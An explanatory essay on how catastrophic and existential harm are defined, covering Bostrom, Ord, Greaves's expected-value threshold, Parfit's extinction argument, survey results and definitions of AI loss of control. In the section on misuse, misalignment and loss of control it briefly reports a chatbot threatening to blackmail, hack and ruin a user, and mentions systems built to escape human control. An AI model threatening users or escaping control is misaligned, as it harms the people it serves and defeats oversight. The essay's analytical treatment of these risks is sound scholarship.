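# Catastrophic and existential harm from AI: where the line is drawn and what depends on it

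## What do "catastrophic" and "existential" mean?

People who study very large risks call a disaster that does serious damage worldwide a global catastrophe. They reserve the term existential catastrophe for an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. A pandemic that killed everyone would be both. One that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in recorded history, but more than seven billion people would survive, and over the following decades or centuries they and their descendants could rebuild most of what they had lost. It would therefore not be an existential catastrophe unless the survivors' civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

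Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) cover both catastrophic and existential harm, often under the single word "catastrophic", which people use for events of very different sizes. Two lines divide these events by severity. The upper line separates existential catastrophes from disasters that humanity could recover from. The lower line separates catastrophes from ordinary harm, the accidents and crimes that courts, insurers and emergency services deal with every week.

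A risk is the chance of an event, while a catastrophe is the event itself. Specialists blur this distinction too. An explainer for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes a paper that gives each pandemic originating in research a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, that makes little sense, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small. The phrase presumably means that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe.

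### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by scope, the size of the group at risk (personal, local or global), and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Endurable risks include the theft of a car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include a fatal car crash (personal) and a genocide (local). Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, and defines it as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

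The part about potential is less obvious, but the word "terminal" helps explain it. For a single person, Bostrom counted a lifetime prison sentence and a permanent, severe brain injury as terminal outcomes, alongside death. In the first two cases, the person survives but loses the life they hoped for. Humanity as a whole could similarly survive but lose its potential.

"Endurable" is just as easy to misread, because it describes the outlook for the species rather than for any particular person or group. Bostrom did not class a conventional world war, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential, because none of them would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He did not think them minor, and he noted that they could be terminal for the cities and peoples they struck.

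He also meant risk in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but on Bostrom's account the test still carried an existential risk, because nobody could be sure at the time. His list of dangers included AI from the start, under the entry "badly programmed superintelligence", which described a machine far more intelligent than people whose goals lead it to wipe them out.

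Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk was now one that could bring about the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could drastically and permanently destroy that life's potential for "desirable future development". The new word "premature" means before humanity reaches what Bostrom calls technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. "Desirable", also new, makes a value judgement explicit, since a future can be long, busy and technically advanced but still bad. He also extended the scale of scope to cover time, adding "pan-generational" above "global" for harms that reach all or almost all future generations. Only harms of that scope could count as existential.

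The 2013 paper divides existential risk into four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good.

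People survive in at least two of these. Bostrom also does not tie "humanity" to the species *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved or altered themselves into something else, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be an improvement.

Technological maturity is a contestable yardstick. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace it to two commitments behind Bostrom's early work. One is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The other is a form of utilitarianism on which a bigger population of happy people is a better one. Beard and Torres point out that most people hold neither view. Someone who rejects both can still agree that extinction and an unbreakable tyranny are existential catastrophes. But under Bostrom's scheme, a contented society that stops inventing things can also count as one,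 and many readers will not see why.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more plainly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and sorts such catastrophes by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans. In an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors lose civilisation and never regain it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. All three are cases of lock-in, a state of the world that has become practically impossible to reverse.

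Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is "the most striking and most graspable form" of existential risk, which is probably why so many writers say "existential" when they mean "extinction". Dystopia is the easiest of his three kinds to overlook, because it need not look like a disaster. The Convergence Analysis explainer lists some of his examples: a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, or one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising what they have given up. Ord compares such a loss to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no suffering on the day of the decision but may harm the child for life.

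Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, as long as very little of the potential is left. Philosophers such as Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, have looked for a formal definition.

### Global catastrophe

"Catastrophic" is the broader term and has always been looser. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) admit on the first page that the term has no sharp definition, and they use it for risks that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster such as a major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small to count. One such as an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does count, even if some region of the world escapes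 unharmed. They leave open whether anything between those sizes counts.

Global catastrophes have been fairly common, even at the higher marker. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars, the famines of British India and many others. By contrast, no existential catastrophe has ever happened.

Seth Baum's (2009) review of the book in the journal *Risk Analysis* turned its loose markers into a firmer definition. It reported that the editors define global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more, and it left out the lower marker and the grey zone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, instead calls a risk catastrophic once it affects about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people today) across a wide area. People need only be affected, not killed,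 so the category includes mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies and surveillance that lets authoritarian governments control hundreds of millions.

The definitions also differ on whether existential risks count as catastrophic, which causes more trouble than the difference in numbers. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophic risk as one that allows eventual recovery, so no risk can be both catastrophic and existential. Someone who hears that an AI system poses "catastrophic but not existential" risk can't learn much from the phrase without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

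### Three measures, two lines

Deaths, geographical reach and permanence are separate measures of harm, though people tend to imagine them rising together. The famine of China's Great Leap Forward killed more than 10 million people inside one country. Bostrom and Cirkovic still count it as a global catastrophe, which suggests that the death toll mattered more in their definition than geographical reach. Another of their examples, a warming of a thousandth of a degree, would affect the entire planet without noticeably harming anyone. The genocides that wiped out several American Indian nations were total and permanent for those peoples, but local on Bostrom's grid. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its population.

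The combination that matters most for AI is permanent harm without deaths. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2020) argues that some existential catastrophes would not be global catastrophes. A worldwide regime might take power with little or no bloodshed, leave the economy running and never fall. Deaths and economic losses in the year it took over would look normal.

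This contradicts the claim that existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic ones, though perhaps less than it first appears. Bostrom and Cirkovic worded their definition in terms of well-being and list worldwide tyranny among their examples, so the definition covers a cruel regime even if it arrived quietly. The subset claim is seriously challenged only by a dystopia whose inhabitants approve of it and feel fine. But anyone who uses only the death and dollar markers will miss both kinds of regime.

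Whether harm is catastrophic depends on how large the damage is, while whether it is existential depends on whether humanity could ever recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be far past the threshold for catastrophe, but it would not be existential because humanity could recover. A lock-in that killed no one could be existential, even though it would not register in the death counts usually used to define catastrophe.

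Laws mostly define catastrophic rather than existential harm, and they set the threshold low, in some cases at 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Bostrom and Cirkovic judged an earthquake that killed 10,000 people, 200 times as many deaths, too small to count as a global catastrophe. A lower threshold is practical for legislators because courts can count deaths and financial losses after an incident. Courts would not exist after human extinction, and they have no comparable way to establish that humanity would never have recovered from a lesser disaster.

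The vocabulary took about two decades to move from philosophy into law. Scientists had warned since the 1940s that nuclear weapons might end the human race, but Beard and Torres date existential risk as a unified field of study to Bostrom's 2002 paper. From 2009 the field grew with the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them made AI a priority, and the movement supported research centres and policy think tanks that worked on it. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and in their declaration they singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity in the most advanced AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) records that by late 2025 loss of control had entered a California statute, Senate Bill 53, and the code of practice that accompanies the European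 Union's AI Act.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

These three terms describe how an AI system comes to do harm, and none of them implies any particular amount of it.

Misuse occurs when people use an AI system to cause harm. Grey and Segerie observe that the system may work exactly as its designers intended. The bad intention comes from the people using it. Misuse ranges from sending a scam email to engineering a pathogen.

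An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives some small examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended either behaviour, and neither came close to causing a catastrophe.

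Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. People usually think of misalignment as the cause, but Bengio and colleagues note that someone could also build or instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free of human control. That would be both misuse and loss of control.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how hard the loss must be to reverse. The European code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the loss to last, so a failure that engineers fixed within a day might qualify. The international report sets a higher bar, with scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control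 is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* did not find adequate support for a common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

The line between catastrophic and existential harm falls roughly where regaining control of AI goes from extremely costly to impossible. If people can still regain control, even at extreme cost, humanity can recover from the disaster. Otherwise, the new state of affairs is locked in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on this difference, but notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe. It expects the results to vary in severity, with dystopia and the complete marginalisation of humanity among them. Whether a permanent loss of control is existential therefore depends on how much of the future's value is lost with it.

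## Where exactly does the existential line run?

Bostrom and Ord both draw the existential line at the loss of humanity's potential, but neither specifies how much must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. In 2023, Greaves, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to make the definition more precise by looking for cases that each candidate definition got wrong. She arrived at something close to a formula, but applying it requires a way of valuing futures and a set of probabilities, and people disagree about both.

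### Why "extinction" is too narrow

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults with it. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. Second, "species" is the wrong word, because Greaves, like Bostrom, thinks it need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* is succeeded by beings that are just as intelligent and just as able to feel. In a footnote she goes further, with a claim many readers will resist: machines that felt nothing could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, as long as they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

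The repaired version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Greaves prefers "Earth-originating" to "on Earth" because it would not be a catastrophe if our descendants had left a ruined Earth and were living well on other planets. But an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of everyone here.

This still leaves out Ord's other two kinds of existential catastrophe, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves adds climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. All three could happen without making extinction come any sooner.

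Not everyone agrees that premature extinction would be terrible. Some theories of population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may never begin, give little or no weight to people who would never exist. Some people hold that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that other animals would be better off without us. People with these views might still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Greaves leaves their case open and assumes, for simplicity, that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She then defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies.

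### Judging by hindsight or by expectation

"As bad as" can mean as bad as things turned out (*ex post*) or as bad as one could reasonably expect at the time (*ex ante*). On the ex post version, an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

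Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes whom the stranger meets and which children are later born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children sets up a permanent tyranny. Judged ex post, by its actual consequences, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though possibly harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and walking past was just as likely to end in disaster. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the drownings are part of a tsunami, would exclude this case, but it would also exclude extinction and lock-in, because most of their harm comes in the centuries that follow.

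The ex ante version replaces value with expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

- **V** is the value of the way the world goes, and **E** is its expected value under a given set of probabilities.
- **p** is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports before taking C into account.
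- **p_C** is the same set, adjusted on the supposition that C happens.
- **p_X** is the same set, adjusted on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain.
- **α** (alpha) is the fraction that counts as "large", somewhere below 1.

The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The bracket on the right is everything that humanity has to lose.

Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on α. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, its value after extinction is 0, and a dictatorship takes over the world. If the dictatorship lasts forever, the future is worth 4, but there is a 25% chance that people will overthrow it and get back to a future worth 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 4 = 28, a loss of 72. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, because the loss exceeds 50, but not if α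 is 90%, because the loss would have to exceed 90.

Greaves suggests 90% for α and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind the vagueness, since the concept itself is vague in the same way. But in the example, setting α at 50% makes the takeover existential if the chance of escape is below about 48%, while setting it at 90% requires that chance to be below about 6%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the regime, and on how bad life under it would be, and still disagree about whether the takeover is existential.

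The choice matters less for some regimes. One of Greaves's cases is a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of around 1% that people will bring it down. With the values above, it counts as existential at either setting. So does a regime so cruel that its future is worse than no future at all. If lasting tyranny is worth −60 instead of 4, the same 25% chance of escape leaves an expected value of −20, a loss of 120, which is a larger loss than extinction.

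In the takeover example, α matters only because nobody knows which of two very different futures will follow. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls the assumption that futures in general fall into two such clusters, very good and very bad, "Dichotomy". If that were true, α could still decide a case while the outcome was uncertain. Once people knew which cluster they were in, the loss would be either nearly total or very small, and both settings of α would give the same answer. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can influence the long-term future in many ways besides changing the chance of an existential catastrophe. If so, futures of middling value are probably common, and α could decide a case even when everyone knew the outcome.

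### Secret lock-in

The formula leaves open how to adjust the probabilities "on the supposition that C happens". Greaves uses a case she calls "Secret lock-in" to distinguish the two ways of doing this.

In one hypothetical case, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. Powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner core knows this. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. The public may later find out the truth. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe was the takeover, and the discovery only informed people of it.

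The usual way to update on new information is conditioning, which means keeping only the possible worlds in which the event happens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is locked in. With the values used above, the expected value of the future is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 4, or 90.4. Solid evidence of lock-in lowers that to 4, a loss of over 95% of what was left. Under conditioning, the discovery itself is therefore an existential catastrophe, even at the 90% setting.

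Greaves's alternative is counterfactual imaging, a tool philosophers use in decision theory for puzzles in which an act is evidence of a good outcome without causing it. It works out what would follow if the event happened, holding fixed everything that came before it. Finding evidence of lock-in does not make a regime harder to remove, so imaging moves the probability of each possible world without lock-in to another world without lock-in, but where people have found misleading evidence of it. The chance of lock-in stays at 10%, and the expected value stays at 90.4.

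Greaves admits that the distinction between a catastrophe and the discovery of bad news makes little practical difference. Nobody would waste money trying to prevent the discovery, because there is no obvious way to make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But without the distinction, learning about a catastrophe would itself count as a catastrophe.

Whether the takeover counts as existential depends on how we describe it. The expected value of the future falls from 100 to 4 if "a permanently locked-in dictatorship takes over", which is plainly existential. But if we say only that "a dictatorship takes over", with a 10% chance of lock-in, the value falls to 90.4, which is nowhere near the threshold. People living through the takeover could use only the second description, because they wouldn't know whether the dictatorship was locked in.

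Greaves considers avoiding the dependence on evidence by using objective chances, of the kind John F. Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A secretly locked-in regime has almost no objective chance of falling, whatever its subjects believe. But it is hard to choose the level of description at which to measure these chances, because physics, psychology and political science might each give a different answer. She therefore leans towards using evidence, though this creates a problem for events that are already known. If a lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the probabilities in 2023 already include it. Supposing that it happened doesn't change them, so the lock-in seems not to count as existential. She proposes judging an event by the probabilities from before it occurred.

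### Nobody can be sure at the time

If the definition is ex post, nobody can be certain in advance which events would be existential catastrophes. Someone who called an AI-assisted takeover existential a year after it happened would be wrong if the regime fell two centuries later. Waiting does not solve the problem, because a society's failure to recover by a given date does not prove that it never will, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They also note that a low estimated chance of recovery is not proof of permanence. A claim that a loss is permanent needs an explanation of why recovery would stay out of reach.

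Frameworks that classify harms by permanence can be hard to apply during an event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* divides losses of control over AI into "bounded" and "strict", using Ord's idea of existential catastrophe as the boundary. A loss is strict if no future action would let society recover. Apart from extinction, it is hard to think of an event that anyone could confidently call strict while it was happening. The category may still be useful for planning, but an emergency team could not use it to decide how to respond.

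The chance of a permanent loss is easier to work with. Even under the ex post definition, people can judge that a certain kind of takeover would very probably last, and that preventing it would therefore reduce existential risk. Under the expected-value definition, they can also judge whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, and a later escape would not make that judgment wrong.

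### Potential and expected value

Most of the field, like Ord, defines existential catastrophe as a loss of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had already tested this definition on two imaginary regimes in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. In one, a totalitarian state with perfect surveillance rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins farming for decades and everyone dies. A definition based on extinction would count the eruption as the existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition, based on potential, correctly places it at the start of the regime, when humanity lost its prospects.

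In the other case, the regime leaves a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether the takeover is existential. It would be strange to say it isn't, since people have the same reasons to prevent it, but also strange to say it is, because if humanity does escape, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, a definition Greaves later refined.

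A single regime can therefore cause two existential catastrophes, one when it takes power and another when removing it becomes impossible. In the numerical example, the takeover cuts the future's expected value from 100 to 28. If the resistance then collapses, the value falls from 28 to 4, a loss of about 86% of what remained. With the threshold at 50%, both events count, so a society that has suffered one existential catastrophe can still have something to protect.

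With the threshold at 90%, neither event counts as existential, even though together they destroy 96% of the original value. A loss that happens in stages can fall below a high threshold unless the stages are treated as one event. This may be a serious weakness, because some of the scenarios that worry people are slow. Convergence Analysis notes that humanity could lose its potential gradually, without an obvious disaster. It also notes that Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return rather than to the damage that follows.

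How far do the two approaches agree? Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that all the definitions they compared would usually give the same answer, and they recommended plain "extinction risk" wherever that is what the speaker means. Greaves argues that the agreement goes deeper, and that a sensible account of potential turns out to be expected value under another name. She gets there by ruling out two other readings of "potential":

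- It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in theory put everyone back, so on this reading humanity would never lose any potential at all. A 1% escape hatch would also be enough to keep a dictatorship from counting.
- It might mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. But many of the scenarios in question, permanent dictatorship included, are catastrophes precisely because people are not expected to behave that well. Assuming good behaviour removes them from view.

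Greaves seems right that "potential" has to be defined in terms of probabilities to give sensible answers. People still use the word mostly because it is short and doesn't require explaining expected value. The remaining differences are small. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, while she prefers those that the evidence supports.

### Whose idea of a good future?

The main difficulty is the symbol V. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose, and listed competing values and loose definitions among the problems. The 2024 version traces the standard definitions to what it calls the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines transhumanism and utilitarianism, which Beard and Torres also found behind Bostrom's early work, with the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

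Cremer and Kemp's best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's scheme puts it in the same class as extinction by nuclear war, and they think many people would probably find it counterintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. They also ask why Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see why a future without industry has to be bad.

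The objection also applies to more abstract definitions, and Cremer and Kemp think these can make the problem worse. Bostrom stated his values, so readers could reject them, but a definition that refers only to "potential" or "value" leaves its author's assumptions unstated. Ord proposes making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection", an unhurried collective discussion of what our potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell which dangers threaten our potential until we have said what it is.

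Greaves's inequality does not answer this, but it does show that the disagreement is about V and that no choice of α would resolve it. Someone who wants trillions of happy beings spread across the galaxy would choose a V under which the billion-year society loses nearly everything, while someone who values fairness and contentment may choose one under which it loses nothing.

Cremer and Kemp also question the thresholds for how severe the destruction must be and how likely it must be to be permanent. They call the split between existential and catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary" because nobody understands societies well enough to say which disasters would permanently change humanity's course, when economists struggle to forecast growth even a year ahead. This is a reasonable objection to sorting particular hazards neatly into two categories, but it weakens the distinction itself less,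 since a boundary can be meaningful even when nobody knows which side a future event will fall on.

One reply to the charge about values is to describe outcomes instead of evaluating them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, perhaps partly because scientists are often discouraged from using openly evaluative terms. The only such definition available is premature extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews only scenarios related to extinction. This makes the subject more manageable but leaves out permanent tyranny, which some may consider about as bad as extinction.

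Greaves allows for a compromise that keeps the evaluative criterion but adds descriptive conditions, chiefly permanence, to pick out the cases that matter in practice. In one hypothetical case, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in constant torment and die without descendants, and the world returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that of extinction. But no realistic danger resembles this, and the loss ends within two centuries. Greaves therefore builds permanence into the definition she prefers, so that an event counts only if much of humanity's expected value is permanently lost. "Permanent" has to mean that the event, judged when it happens, lowers expectations for the whole of the future. Otherwise the earlier puzzle returns, because an event would no longer count as a catastrophe if humanity later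 recovered by luck.

Descriptive conditions don't remove values, since someone has to decide which cases matter. Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists study what causes global catastrophes and extinction, while the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society are treated as separate subjects, open to wider public deliberation. They accept that most moral outlooks treat extinction as something to avoid, and they suggest that listing dystopias hardly anyone would want would be an easier start than agreeing on humanity's potential. That list might be similar to Greaves's.

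### Two definitions from late 2026

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026 about how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, define three endpoints instead of using a single scale: the death of every living human, a permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over where civilisation goes. Whether AI could bring about the third without mass death is a separate question. The endpoints can overlap and need not occur in any particular order, and Sienicki and Sienicki see no need to measure them in a common unit. A death toll would wrongly rank a disaster that killed almost everyone, but left the survivors a workable route to recovery, as worse than one that left a large, healthy and prosperous population permanently powerless.

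Treating the endpoints separately also requires care in combining their probabilities. Suppose that, after some AI failure, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. If the endpoints are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is the product of these figures, about 73%. If the same chain of events would cause all three, the chance is 90%, and if no two ever occur together, it is 70%.

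A government could in principle use Greaves's formula to judge whether a small chance of extinction is worse than a larger chance of disempowerment, but a list of endpoints doesn't allow that comparison. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their list still requires a normative judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and whose. They also count a collapse as existential only if it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential, so their definition still relies on the contested word "potential".

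Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, come at the problem from computer science. Theorists who study AI with the wrong goals usually measure its performance against the best possible result. But an AI system can fall far short of the best and still do good. Measuring against the worst possible result is no better, because that is what a malicious system would aim for, and the usual worry is a system that does damage while pursuing something else. Their November 2026 paper uses two other reference points. The baseline value, B, is what happens if nobody deploys the AI agent at all. The orthogonal value, O, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. An agent's expected performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta, between 0 and 1) if:

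V ≤ η × O + (1 − η) × B

A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than the baseline, but only by a small fraction of the distance to O. In a toy grid world where B is about 7.8 and O is 0, performance of 3.9 or lower is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

Catastrophe, on this account, means undoing what people have built up. The building game Minecraft gives a more vivid illustration. Suppose a player spends a long time building a city and then brings in an AI agent to help. If some process filled the map with blocks at random, the city would be gone, which is roughly what O represents. That is still better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

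Marklund and colleagues' definition closely resembles Greaves's formula. Both take expected value, compare the loss with a fixed span, and use a fraction to set how much loss is too much. But Marklund and colleagues use the preferences of the agent's designer, which may differ from humanity's, and they don't require the loss to be permanent. Their measure also gives less weight to later rewards. In their grid world, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a steady loss that ends after 20 steps scores 88% as bad as the same loss continued for ever. The definition can distinguish a broken vase from a ruined city, but at that discount rate, whether anyone could rebuild the city afterwards would make little difference to the score.

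## Why treat extinction as far worse than a disaster that nearly causes it?

Greaves's formula rests on the assumption that early extinction would be enormously bad. The best-known argument for that assumption comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who asks readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

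Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. He asked which of the two differences is greater, and expected most people to choose the one between peace and the 99% war, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors as well would add 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought that the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

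### Parfit's argument

The argument needs four premises. Parfit spells out the length of the future and leaves much of the rest implicit.

1. The survivors of the 99% war, or their descendants, would rebuild. (If they never did, the two wars would be much closer in value.)
2. The future could be very long. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, less than a second of it would have passed.
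3. Life in that future would be good on the whole.
4. It is bad for a good future not to happen, even if nobody is left to miss it.

Parfit expected two groups that agree on little else to support his view. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness that could ever exist. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world. If the highest achievements in these lie in future centuries, extinction would prevent them. Parfit's example of a young field was non-religious ethics, which he thought people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

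A rough calculation shows how much depends on the length of the future. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion in peacetime, while after the 99% war it grows from 80 million survivors by 1% a year until it is back at 8 billion, which takes about 460 years. Suppose also that every year of anyone's life counts equally.

| If humanity would otherwise last | Years of life lost in the 99% war | Further years lost if everyone dies | Second loss divided by first |
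|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 790 billion | 14 billion | 0.02 |
| 720 years | 2.9 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 1 |
| 10,000 years | 2.9 trillion | 77 trillion | 27 |
| 1 million years | 2.9 trillion | 8,000 trillion | 2,800 |
| 1 billion years | 2.9 trillion | 8 million trillion | 2.8 million |

On these assumptions, a future of a little over seven centuries, rather than a billion years, is enough to make Parfit right about which loss is larger. His claim that the difference is vast depends on a much longer future.

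### Maxipok

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to every existential catastrophe, including those with survivors, and turned it into a rule of thumb for people trying to do good impartially. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that he made a stronger claim to utilitarians who count total happiness, writing that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

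In support of the rule, Bostrom's 2013 paper gave 10^16 future lives as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, which assumes a population of one billion lasting a billion years, with each person living for a century. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion future lives on average, more than the 8 billion people alive today. If only those 8 billion people were counted, the same reduction would save 8,000 lives on average.

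The same arithmetic implies that safety matters more than speed. If humanity could have a good future lasting a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 10 million years to the expected length of that future. Anyone who cares only about that length should therefore accept a delay of millions of years in return for the cut. Few people reason this way about anything else, which is a reason to examine the premises closely.

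### What people say when asked

Parfit was guessing about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 2019) put his question to samples of the British and American public, to students at Oxford, and to people who named existential risk as their most important cause. They lowered the death toll in the smaller disaster from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable, and replaced nuclear war with "a catastrophe".

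Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put "no catastrophe" first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. The table gives the share who did so in each group, including those that answered a changed version of the question.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
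|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors reach a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. The zebra and sterility versions tested whether sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the loss of the species, and the British answers suggest that it does. In the American sample, the rise in the sterility version was small enough to be due to chance.

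We can't tell from the plain question which of Parfit's premises people reject. Someone who picks the first 80% may think unborn people don't matter, doubt that the survivors would recover, or expect the future to be grim. The version with the excellent future removes most of those doubts by stipulating that humanity recovers, lasts for a very long time, and has no more war, crime or depression. In that version, two-thirds or more of each group agreed with Parfit, though a quarter to a third of the public still did not. This is decent evidence that most people accept his reasoning once they grant his picture of the future.

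Most participants devoted to existential risk judged extinction to be far worse even without the prompt. But only 28 of them answered without it, and the researchers had recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups on existential risk, so many had probably met the argument before.

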